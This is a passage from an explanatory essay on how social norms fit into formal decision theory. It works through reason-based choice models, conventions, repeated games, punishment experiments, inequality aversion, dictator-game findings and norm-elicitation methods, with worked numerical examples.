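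Critics doubt that Centaur tells us much about how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat strings of up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued that it may have learned a shortcut, because a model trained in this way could still predict choices well in some tasks without the task instructions. People often repeat their recent choices, so those choices may be enough to predict the next one. Even if Centaur has no such flaw, we can't tell from a prediction that Ines will go to the cinema whether she is going because of a promise or a bad knee.

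### Dietrich and List's model of reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have tried to put reasons into the formal theory itself. In a series of papers from 2013 onwards, they model a person who has one stable ranking but does not apply it to the options directly. She applies it to the properties of the options that matter to her at the time. The model works in four steps:

1. List the properties of each option. Some, such as being a piece of fruit, belong to the option wherever it appears. Others, such as being the last apple in the bowl, depend on the menu as well.
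2. Ask which properties motivate the person in this context. Dietrich and List call them motivationally salient.
3. Cross out all the other properties, so that each option is left with a bundle of salient ones.
4. Rank the bundles. The ranking of bundles is the same in every context, and she chooses the option whose bundle comes highest.

Let P(x, K) be the set of properties that option x has in context K, and let M(K) be the set of properties that are salient in K. The bundle for x is P(x, K) ∩ M(K), the set of salient properties that x has in K. The person prefers x to y in K exactly when the bundle for x ranks above the bundle for y.

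For Sen's polite guest, two properties are enough. An option can be sweet, and it can be rude. Suppose he ranks the three bundles that come up as follows:

{sweet} > { } > {sweet, rude}.

The empty bundle stands for taking nothing. The table shows what he does in three contexts.

| Context | Salient properties | Bundle for taking an apple | Bundle for taking nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
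| Two apples in the bowl | sweet, rude | {sweet} | { } | Takes an apple |
| One apple in the bowl | sweet, rude | {sweet, rude} | { } | Takes nothing |
| One apple, and he is too hungry to think of manners | sweet | {sweet} | { } | Takes the apple |

The context affects the guest in two ways. Between the first row and the second, he cares about the same things, but taking an apple has become rude. Between the second row and the third, taking the apple is just as rude, but he no longer cares that it is. A defender of expected utility theory can easily handle the first change by redescribing the outcomes. To handle the second, they would have to say that rudely eating an apple when hungry is a different outcome from rudely eating one when not hungry, and the model explains why the guest treats the two differently.

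The model can also reproduce the attraction effect. Suppose someone prefers a likely win to a large prize, unless the large prize clearly beats another option on the menu. She will take the 73% chance of $12 when there are only two gambles, and the 28% chance of $33 when the decoy is added. If she doesn't notice that the $33 gamble beats the decoy when the odds are shown on a wheel, that property isn't salient and the decoy has no effect. In its basic form, though, the model contains no probabilities. It can treat "a likely win" as a property, but unlike expected utility theory, it can't calculate how likely a win must be to make up for a smaller prize.

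### What the model forbids

A model in which people's motives can change from one context to the next may look as if it allows anything. But Dietrich and List proved that a single ranking of bundles exists only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. Two of them are easy to state:

- If two options have exactly the same salient properties, she must be indifferent between them.
- If another property becomes salient and neither option has it, her preference between them must stay the same.

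The first condition implies that the hungry guest cannot prefer an apple from a full bowl to the last apple in a bowl, because he considers only that both are sweet. The second implies that a poster about organic farming can change which of two apples he prefers if one is organic, but not if neither is.

The guest's behaviour must also be consistent across contexts. If he leaves the last apple on Monday with both sweetness and rudeness in mind, he can't take the last one on Friday with the same two properties in mind. Changes in salience alone also can't produce every kind of reversal. Suppose that sweetness is the only property on the list and that he takes an apple when there are two. When there is only one, either its sweetness counts and he takes it, or nothing counts and he is indifferent, so he can never strictly prefer to go without. To explain why he leaves the last apple, we have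 to add rudeness to the list.

The model allows us to add it, or any other property that would make the choices fit, so Hodgson's complaint about unlimited redescription applies here too. Shafir and colleagues admitted a similar problem with reasons in general when they wrote that almost anything can count as a reason.

The custody problem shows how easily a researcher could fit the properties to the choices. If awarding custody makes the parents' merits salient and denying it makes their faults salient, the model gives the result from 1993, because both Parent B's merits and Parent B's faults rank above Parent A's. If later experiments had found the opposite, a researcher could have fit the model to that result just as well by saying that people who award custody worry about what might go wrong, while people who deny it think about what the child would lose.

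Shafir and colleagues use "reasons" for whatever affects a decision, whether or not the person could name it. This makes sense in psychology, but it leaves the researcher to work out what the reasons were. Asking people for their reasons would limit the researcher's freedom in doing this, but people are often wrong about what influenced them.

The objection is less serious when researchers say in advance what will make a property salient, because their prediction can then fail. Simonson predicted that people who had to justify their choices would be more drawn to the option that beat the decoy. Frederick and colleagues predicted that replacing percentages with a wheel would weaken the effect. A rule for salience can also be learned from one set of choices and tested on another, which is how Peterson and colleagues tested their mixture of theories. Their program learned from some pairs of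 gambles when to use each utility function, then predicted choices between pairs it had not seen. Nobody has yet tested Dietrich and List's model on that scale, which would require listing the properties of thousands of options before anyone chose between them.

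## Can self-interested maximisers produce and keep norms?

In Dietrich and List's model, rudeness can matter to the polite guest, but the model doesn't explain why. Some philosophers and economists have instead tried starting with people who care only about their own payoffs and asking whether they would end up following norms anyway. If so, the thin theory could explain why norms exist, as well as how people act once they care about them.

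### Which side of the road to drive on

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the most successful account of this kind. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep to their right, or both to their left, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets 0. If a driver thinks the other will keep right with probability q, her expected utility is q from keeping right and 1 − q from keeping left, so she keeps right whenever q is above ½. Where nearly everyone keeps right, nobody can gain by switching to the left alone. Everyone keeping left, as in Britain, would be an equally good equilibrium.

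For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do. There must also be some other regularity that could have served instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis was the first to analyse common knowledge explicitly.

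A convention can arise without anyone proposing it or agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this point to Hume, who described two men in a boat coming to row in time without exchanging promises. People can settle on whatever stands out, which is often what they did last time. Language must have started in something like this way because, as Bertrand Russell remarked, people who could not yet speak could hardly have agreed to adopt one.

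Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who drives on the wrong side acts against other people's preferences as well as her own, so they will blame her.

But many norms don't solve problems of this kind. If everyone else waits in a queue, a self-interested person does best by pushing in, and the trader with an honest partner does best by sending an empty box. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, therefore thinks that coordination conventions explain only a small range of norms. The political scientist Russell Hardin tried to extend them to organisations. He argued that members of Congress work through its committees because replacing the committee system would be too hard for any of them. Anderson answers that they need committees only because they want to pass laws, an aim that comes from their job and not from self-interest. Purely self-interested members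 would collect their salaries and do nothing. Hardin could say that voters would then throw them out, but he would have to explain why self-interested voters would bother to vote.

### Trading with the same person again

The two traders can do better if they expect to keep exchanging parcels. Suppose each sends the goods until one of them sends an empty box, after which both send empty boxes forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to a euro from the next exchange compared with a euro from this one. δ is lower if she is impatient or thinks the exchanges might stop.

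If she stays honest, she gets 3 every time, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she cheats now, she gets 5 once and 1 every time after that, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A perfectly patient trader will cheat if they think there is only a 40% chance of another exchange after each one, but not if they think there is a 60% chance. The threat to retaliate is believable because once each trader expects an empty box from the other, sending one is the best either can do. But if both know which exchange will be the last, they will cheat in that one. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, so they will cheat from the first.

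Even when trading has no known end, honesty is only one of many equilibria. If each trader expects the other always to cheat, both will always cheat. They could also settle into a pattern in which he always sends the goods and she sends an empty box every second time. She would average 4 and he would average 1.5, which he accepts because refusing would leave him with 1. If they punish any departure from the pattern by cheating forever, neither can gain by departing alone, provided both are patient enough (a discount factor of 0.85 is sufficient). Self-interest therefore doesn't explain why people so often have norms of equal treatment.

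The threshold of 0.5 also depends on payoffs the theorist supplies. If cheating an honest partner paid €11, the threshold would rise to (11 − 3)/(11 − 1), or 0.8. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, complain that modellers have to summarise very complicated situations in a few numbers, and that small changes in those numbers can change the result greatly. They think repeated prisoner's dilemmas fit friends, families and co-workers better than strangers who may never meet again.

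Businesses can turn strangers into repeat customers, for example by using brand names. Anderson replies that a traveller who eats at a different Burger King each day is playing a repeated game only if the restaurants act as one company. Otherwise each owner could cheat her without losing her future business. The owners must therefore have solved a cooperation problem among themselves before the repeated-game model applies to her.

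### Norms as traffic lights

When there are several equilibria, a norm may help people know which one to expect. The mathematician Robert Aumann formalised this idea in the 1970s. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads together. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10. Without a signal to follow, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to go with probability 2/13, which gives each an average of about 0.15.

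A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time raises this average to 1.5. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so she waits, because 1 is better than −10. On green, she expects the other to wait, so she goes and gets 2 instead of 0. Both obey the light out of self-interest, without any police. Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium.

In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf used correlated equilibrium to extend Lewis's account of convention. The economist Herbert Gintis, in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009), compared a social norm to a choreographer who gives each dancer a part that suits her as long as the others dance theirs. A norm of fair dealing could work this way for our traders by leading them to expect honesty every time instead of only every second time.

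But a signal can only direct self-interested people towards something that is already an equilibrium. If the traders will meet just once, a sign saying "be honest" gives neither a reason to send the goods, because cheating still pays more. Gintis didn't think self-interest was enough either. He held that people are also disposed to follow norms for their own sake, and that nobody could derive a society's norms from the rationality of its members.

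### Who will do the punishing?

Sanctions can make honesty an equilibrium even in a single exchange. If the traders' guild fines anyone who sends an empty box €3, cheating an honest partner earns €2 instead of €5, and cheating a cheat loses €2 instead of earning €1. Honesty is then better whatever the partner does. But someone has to investigate complaints and collect the fines. If this costs a member €1 and earns her nothing, every member would rather leave it to somebody else.

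The guild could fine members who fail to collect fines, but then someone must collect those fines too. In a repeated game, people can avoid this regress by all following one rule that tells them to punish anyone who breaks it, including anyone who fails to punish when the rule requires it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that very patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes this way. The strategies in their proof reward players who punished others at a loss to themselves.

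This shows that self-interested people could enforce a norm, but Anderson doubts that people actually enforce norms this way. We rarely punish anyone for failing to punish. We even have norms against enforcing some norms. It is rude to point out someone's rudeness, and children look down on tell-tales even when they agree with the rule that was broken.

### Paying to punish strangers

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish when they have nothing to gain from it. In the main experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so it earned 1.6 for the group but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. If all four gave everything, each would finish the round with 32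 tokens instead of 20. A player who kept all her tokens while the other three gave all of theirs would finish with 44.

Everyone played ten rounds like this and ten rounds with punishment, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, the players saw what each member of the group had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings from that round by 10%. Giving someone one point cost the punisher 1 token, and giving ten cost 30. In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the computer drew new groups before each round, usually from a pool of 24. The players knew in advance that each set would last ten rounds. If they had all cared only about money, and had known this about one another, nobody would have punished or contributed.

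The table gives the average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, most people were contributing nothing by the last round. With punishment, 82.5% of those in stable groups were contributing everything. Players mainly punished people who gave less than the others, and punished them more the further they fell short. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as that option was removed.

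Perhaps some players punished hoping to meet the same person again after she had learned her lesson. Fehr and Gächter checked this with 48 more people, who played six rounds with punishment and six without. They promised these players that no two of them would meet twice within either set of rounds. Contributions did not differ significantly from those of the other strangers, and these players still punished in the last round. Elster (2005) notes that such punishment may benefit third parties. If Ines punishes a free rider she will never meet again, he may be more generous to the people he meets next.

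Someone who wants to see a free rider suffer can maximise her utility by paying to punish him, so these results refute only the assumption that everyone cares about nothing but money. Some of the players who contributed may still have been as selfish as the standard model assumes, because contributing was a sensible way to avoid punishment. Self-interested people can keep a norm going if enough other people will pay to enforce it.

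Fehr and Gächter think that anger makes people pay to punish free riders. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 while the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rest had given only 3 to 7, the median was 4.

Angry people don't always support cooperation. In a similar experiment that Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities and published in 2008, players in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, often punished people who had contributed more than they had. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it tends to be more common where cooperation is low. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* notes that this is only a correlation, so antisocial punishment may be the cause of low cooperation rather than its result. Either way, letting people punish one another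 is not enough to produce a norm of contributing.

### Are people following habits from daily life?

A defender of self-interest can reply that people bring their habits into the laboratory. In daily life we mostly deal with people we will see again, so honesty is usually in our interest. The psychologist David Rand has argued that this is why we come to cooperate by intuition, and that we need to stop and think to notice when cheating would benefit us more.

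Andrew Delton and colleagues made a related argument about evolution in 2011. People can rarely be sure that they will never meet someone again, and mistaking a lasting partnership for a one-off exchange does more harm than the opposite mistake. Suppose a trader meets someone who will be honest until she cheats him and will then cheat her forever. If they keep trading and her discount factor is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to her and cheating is worth 14. If they trade only once, cheating earns her 2 more than honesty. She should therefore be honest whenever the chance of a lasting partnership is above 2/(2 + 16), or one in nine. Honesty is still the better choice if she is 85% sure that she will never see him again. In computer simulations, Delton and colleagues found that natural selection could favour cooperating even in encounters that looked like one-offs.

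The evidence for Rand's view is mixed. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported that people gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds. In 2017, researchers in 21 laboratories repeated the test with about 3,500 people and found almost no difference. A gap appeared only when they excluded the many people who missed the deadline, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

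Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested this more directly in an experiment published in 2016. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For some, each game was very likely to continue after every round, so cooperating could be in their interest. For others, it was very likely to stop. Later in the same session, those who had played the long games were more generous to strangers in one-off games and more willing to punish selfishness, so people do carry over what they have learned.

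Anderson objects that habits would not explain why cooperation varies so much with the setting, such as how much people trust one another or how much they would lose if the others did not cooperate. Fehr and Gächter's players also adjusted quickly. When nobody could punish, the strangers gave about half as much as the partners, and both groups gave less as the rounds went by. Rand could answer that different settings trigger different habits, but then he needs to say in advance what will trigger each one, just as Dietrich and List need a rule for salience.

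Even a well-supported account of this kind would change the claim that defenders of self-interest are making. If people cooperate in one-off games because cooperation benefited their ancestors, or benefited them in recent dealings, then natural selection or self-interest explains how they acquired the disposition to cooperate, but a person who now pays to punish a stranger is still not doing what is best for herself.

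### Anderson's critique

Anderson's main argument is that incentives can sustain a norm only if some people already treat it as binding. She calls this feature normativity, meaning that the members of a group believe they all ought to comply. Incentives come from people who reward and punish others, so a theorist has to explain why those people do so. If they do so because they accept the norm, she argues, then accepting it also gives them a reason to comply themselves, apart from any incentive.

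One way to avoid Anderson's conclusion is to find a punishment that requires no sacrifice from the people who impose it. Disapproval is the obvious candidate, since people feel it whether they want to or not. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who leaves her seat to go to the toilet. Nobody takes it, and Sugden thinks this is because everyone in the carriage would resent the person who did. Anderson replies that if these passengers can resent a wrong done to somebody else, they can also reproach themselves for committing one, so they don't need other people's resentment to keep them out of the seat. And someone who cared nothing for other people's interests would have little reason to care about their resentment.

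Anderson also argues that if the members' own opinion of a norm made no difference to them, they could go on enforcing a norm that all of them thought harmful. Timur Kuran has argued that something like this happened in Eastern Europe, where people obeyed Communist norms that hardly anyone still believed in, because each thought that the others did. The norms collapsed once everyone knew that the others didn't believe in them either. Anderson takes this to show that such a norm can survive only while people are mistaken about one another's beliefs. She adds that among Swiss taxpayers, neither the chance of getting caught nor the size of the penalty predicts how much tax they evade.

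Anderson's argument is weakest in the step from punishing to complying. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* describes an experiment in which people who contributed only when they faced punishment were as ready to punish others as people who cooperated willingly. Anderson could say that the free riders had a reason to contribute and ignored it. But they could also have punished out of anger at seeing someone else do well at their expense, without thinking that anyone ought to contribute. Such anger might keep contributions up for a while, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the group would call the punishment deserved, which is part of what makes a standard a norm.

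Anderson's argument also leaves a large role for incentives. It requires only that a core of influential people accept a norm, and she grants that sanctions may be necessary to get everyone else to follow it. Sanctions also reassure people who are willing to cooperate but don't want to be the only ones.

### Rules in equilibrium

An equilibrium theorist can reply that enforcing a norm often requires little sacrifice. A trader who hears that someone sends empty boxes loses little by refusing to deal with him, and she may enjoy passing on the story. Refusing is in her own interest, whether or not she believes he broke an obligation. This explains enforcement in the guild well, but it works less well for littering or tax evasion, where each person is harmed too little for enforcement to be worth the trouble.

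In 2015, the philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks set out a more general answer. Some theorists define institutions as rules and others as equilibria, and Guala and Hindriks argue that each definition needs the other. A speed limit that everybody ignores is a rule, but it doesn't organise anyone's driving. An equilibrium, though, needn't involve rules. Some male butterflies compete for sunny patches in a wood, and the one that arrives second gives way. They follow a stable pattern that they couldn't state or decide to change.

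Guala and Hindriks therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium. Suppose two tribes want to graze their cattle on the same land, and would lose more by fighting than by giving way. If everyone accepts the rule "graze only on your own side of the river", the river works like the traffic light. Each tribe has an incentive to follow the rule as long as the other does. The rule also describes the pattern in words, so the tribes can teach it to their children, or agree on a new boundary if the river dries up.

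This explains why so many lasting norms come with incentives, and why a new law often fails when it asks people to do what nobody else is doing. But a herder may also think she ought to stay on her side of the river, even when nobody would notice her cattle across it. Guala and Hindriks can represent this by lowering her payoff when she breaks the rule. If the grass across the river is worth 3 to her and breaking the rule subtracts 4, she keeps her cattle at home. Anderson could accept the arithmetic and ask why breaking the rule lowers the herder's payoff at all when nobody is watching. If it does so because she thinks the rule binds her, the equilibrium depends on the attitude that the theorist hoped to derive from it.

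## Adding norms to the utility function

In the example of the two tribes, the herder keeps her cattle at home because breaking the rule subtracts 4 from her payoff. Many economists use terms like this, still assuming that people maximise utility but letting utility depend on more than a person's own money. It may also depend on what others receive, what others consider appropriate, the person's self-image, or even how her options are worded. These additions are most useful when researchers can measure them independently of the choices they are trying to explain.

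### Caring about what others receive

Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game. One person, the dictator, gets some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. The stranger can't refuse or retaliate, so a dictator who cares only about her own money will keep it all. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, reports that usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and that they give about 20% of the money on average.

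Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explain such gifts by a dislike of inequality. If Ines receives x and the stranger receives y, her utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

α measures how much she minds having less than the stranger, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0, and that it is below 1 because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead.

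Suppose Ines is a dictator with $10 and her β is 0.6. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to her, giving $2 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, and giving $5 is worth 5, so she splits the money equally. If her β were 0.4, the same three choices would be worth 6, 5.6 and 5, and she would keep everything. Each dollar she gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, so she gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

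Many people playing the dictator give $2 or $3 out of $10, which the formula allows only when β is exactly 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead does not grow in proportion to their lead.

The formula does better with punishment. Someone with an α of 4 will give up $1 to make a person who has more lose over $1.25, which could explain why some players paid to punish free riders. The formula can also explain why fair-minded people sometimes behave selfishly. When nobody can punish, a single selfish player may lead everyone else to stop contributing to a joint project, because they don't want to end up with less than he does. When people can punish, a few players who dislike inequality may be enough to make the selfish ones contribute.

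Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's giving fits any utility function. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is the consistency condition behind Afriat's theorem. Their 176 students divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, much as the Dutch panel divided points between two accounts. The number of tokens and their value to each person changed between decisions. In one decision, for example, a student had 40 tokens worth three points each if she kept them and one point each if she passed them on. In another, these values were reversed. On average, students passed on 8 tokens in the first case and 12.8 in the second, where they gave up fewer points for each point the stranger received.

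Eighteen students made inconsistent choices, and only three of them fell below the 0.95 threshold that Choi and colleagues later used. The test was fairly demanding, since between 78% and 95% of simulated people who chose at random made inconsistent choices, depending on the number of decisions. About 23% of the students always kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave each token to whoever would get more from it. The others fell between these types.

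In *Giving according to GARP*, a later commentary on the experiment, Eckel (2021) concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to prices in a shop. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Kariv and Markovits (2005) collected more data on each person and also found that people whose choices were consistent differed widely in how much they cared about others. In a 2025 review, Fehr and Charness conclude that most people have social preferences of some kind and that only a minority are purely self-interested.

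These results are good evidence that generosity can be as orderly as selfishness. But Andreoni and Miller kept the setting the same throughout. They expected that changing the game's description or the players' anonymity might change people's preferences, and left that question for later work.

### What happens when dictators can take

In his experiment, List paired students at the University of Maryland with strangers. Both students in a pair got $5, and one of them, the dictator, got another $5 that she could share. In the baseline version, she could only give. In the second version, she could also take up to $1 from the stranger, and in the third, up to $5. In the last version, she could again take up to $5, but both students had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

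| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative average means that dictators took more than they gave.

By Sen's property alpha, a dictator with a fixed ranking of the final payoffs won't switch from giving $1 to giving nothing just because she can also take $1. If she switches to taking $1, she must prefer taking $1 to giving $1, and giving $1 to doing neither. Few people can have such an unusual ranking, yet the share of dictators who gave something fell by half when taking was allowed. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain this, because someone whose β is high enough to make her give will not want to take.

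The baseline group was small, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

List suggests that the options changed the social norm. When a dictator can only give, giving nothing is the most selfish thing she can do. When she can also take, she can give nothing and still feel she has behaved decently. In the last version, everyone had worked for the money, and about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, which fits this explanation. Fehr and Charness also review evidence that people judge inequality differently when it comes from merit rather than luck.

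A less flattering explanation is that dictators do what they think the experimenter wants. Someone who receives $5 and a form asking how much she would like to pass on may conclude that she is supposed to pass on something. Bardsley considered this possibility, asking in his title whether giving was "altruism or artefact". The two explanations are hard to tell apart from choices alone, since in both the dictator is working out what people expect of her.

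### Measuring a norm before anyone chooses

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber found a way to measure norms separately from behaviour. They asked 199 people to read about a dictator game without playing it and to rate each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. They then picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

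The payment turned the task into a coordination game, like choosing a side of the road. A rater who privately thinks it acceptable for dictators to keep everything still does best by giving the answer she expects from the others. If they all draw on a shared norm to guess one another's answers, the ratings will reveal it. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because people might have chosen it just to match one another.

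Some raters read about a standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. Others read about a "bully" game, in which each starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions of the money, so any theory in which only final payoffs matter predicts the same choices in both. But a dictator who wants to end up with $8 has to give $2 in the first game and take $3 in the second.

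Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to numbers from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. They then assumed that the utility of an action a is

u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the dictator ends up with, N(a) is the average rating, and β and γ are the weights she gives to money and to the norm. (This β has nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's.) When they fitted the formula to the choices of a separate group of dictators, β came out at 0.656 and γ at 1.858. In the standard game, keeping all $10 has a rating of −0.80, so its utility is 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.80) = 5.07. The table gives the results for four of the divisions.

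| Dictator and stranger end with | Standard: rating | Standard: utility | Bully: rating | Bully: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | 5.07 | −0.90 | 4.89 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | 4.43 | −0.67 | 4.00 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | 4.20 | −0.09 | 3.77 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 0.93 | 5.01 |

Keeping everything is rated higher in the standard game than in the bully game, while splitting equally is rated higher in the bully game. Ratings for the divisions in between drop the most when the dictator has to take money to reach them. From the ratings alone, Krupka and Weber predicted that bully dictators would split equally more often, and that those who didn't would more often take everything.

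The 106 dictators, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, chose in private. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of dictators split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who left the stranger less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant.

The formula predicts the exact numbers less well. Krupka and Weber assume that people choose options with higher utility more often, but not always. On that assumption, in the standard game the utilities in the table imply about 84 equal splits for every 100 dictators who keep everything. The actual numbers were 8 and 16, or 50 for every 100. In the bully game the formula implies 113 for every 100, which almost exactly matches the actual numbers of 18 and 16.

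The two weights were estimated from these same choices, so a better test is whether they also predict choices in another experiment. Krupka and Weber applied them to an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber in which dictators could leave with $10 without the stranger ever learning that there had been a game. With this option, sharing fell by about half. Raters saw leaving quietly as nearly neutral, at −0.07, although it left both people with the same amount of money as playing and keeping everything. Krupka and Weber could predict the general pattern of the change using the weights from their own experiment.

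They could also predict the direction of List's result. Keeping the whole $5 was rated −0.75 when dictators could only give, but −0.26 when they could also take a dollar. However, the weights predicted more fairness than List found. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, dictators were willing to give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In List's, where less money was at stake, they were willing to give up $2.67. People's concern for norms may therefore be less stable, or harder to express in dollars, than a single pair of weights suggests.

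Almost all the raters judged an equal split very appropriate, yet most dictators did something else, which suggests the raters weren't just predicting what dictators would do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, also found that dictators, recipients and outsiders gave much the same ratings, so the raters don't seem to bend the norm to suit themselves. Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo later tested whether people would match their answers on something other than the norm if the researchers made it stand out. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, the method mostly held up, especially where the norm was clear.

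When there is no clear norm, an average rating can hide disagreement. In the standard game, 43% of raters thought it very appropriate to give away all $10 and 26% thought it very inappropriate, but the average rating, 0.18, looks like mild approval.

### Expectations about other people

Krupka and Weber's formula doesn't include what the dictator expects others to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes such expectations central to her account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She thinks people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. Someone who queues at home may push forward at a foreign bus stop where nobody else is queuing.

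Bicchieri's utility function takes a player's material payoff and subtracts k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the violator. The number k measures how sensitive the player is to that norm. If one of the two traders who exchange parcels sends an empty box to an honest partner, she gets 5, and he gets 0 instead of 3. Her utility is 5 − 3k, compared with 3 for sending the goods, so she will be honest if k is at least ⅔.

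If she expects him to send an empty box, the norm no longer requires her to send anything. Cheating then gives her 1 and honesty at most 0, so she cheats. If both traders are sensitive enough to the norm, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which both can be honest or both can cheat, depending on what they expect from each other.

In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told dictators in a dictator game what earlier participants had done and what those participants had thought people should do. When the two conflicted, dictators mostly did what others had done. A campaign against fare dodging that emphasizes how many people do it may therefore encourage others to do it too.

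But measuring a breach by the harm it does makes other behavior harder to explain. If the norm is to split equally, a dictator who leaves a stranger with $2 deprives him of $3 in both the standard game and the bully game. Bicchieri's function can explain why people behave differently in the two games only if the norm, or their sensitivity to it, also differs. Krupka and Weber's ratings, by contrast, show that people think taking is worse than failing to give.

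### Following a rule that helps nobody

In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov tried to measure how much each person cares about norms in general. In their task, a participant walks a figure across a screen past a series of red traffic lights. The instructions say the rule is to wait for green, but she loses money for every second she takes and faces no penalty for walking through a red light. The longer she waits, the more she seems to care about following rules.

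People who waited longer also tended to give more in the dictator game, and groups of such people were better at keeping up contributions to a joint project. Waiting at the lights helped nobody, so kindness probably doesn't explain it. If the same people obey a pointless rule and share money with strangers, some of what looks like concern for others may be respect for norms. Researchers could also use Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's measure to estimate each person's γ in models like Krupka and Weber's, instead of inferring it from her giving.

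In 2025, Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo published a much larger study of this kind, with just over 14,000 participants. In the basic experiment, 55% to 70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. Neither Fehr and Schmidt's formula nor Bicchieri's gives people a reason to follow such a rule, because there is no inequality and no victim. Expectations about other people also affected whether participants complied.

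Participants may still have thought the researchers wanted them to follow the rule, which would make these experiments weaker evidence of how people treat pointless rules when nobody is studying them.

### Identities and words

In *Economics and Identity* (2000), George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton make utility depend on a person's sense of self. In their model, society sorts people into categories, such as men and women, and each category comes with ideas about how its members should look and behave. People gain or lose utility depending on how well they live up to these ideas and on what others do.

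Suppose that skipping a tedious safety check saves a nurse effort worth 2 units of utility. If she thinks of herself as a nurse above all, she might lose self-respect worth 3 units by skipping it, so she does the check without extra pay. A colleague who sees nursing as just a job loses no self-respect by skipping it, and the hospital would have to pay him a bonus worth at least 2 units to do it. The hospital can therefore save money by getting staff to identify with their work.

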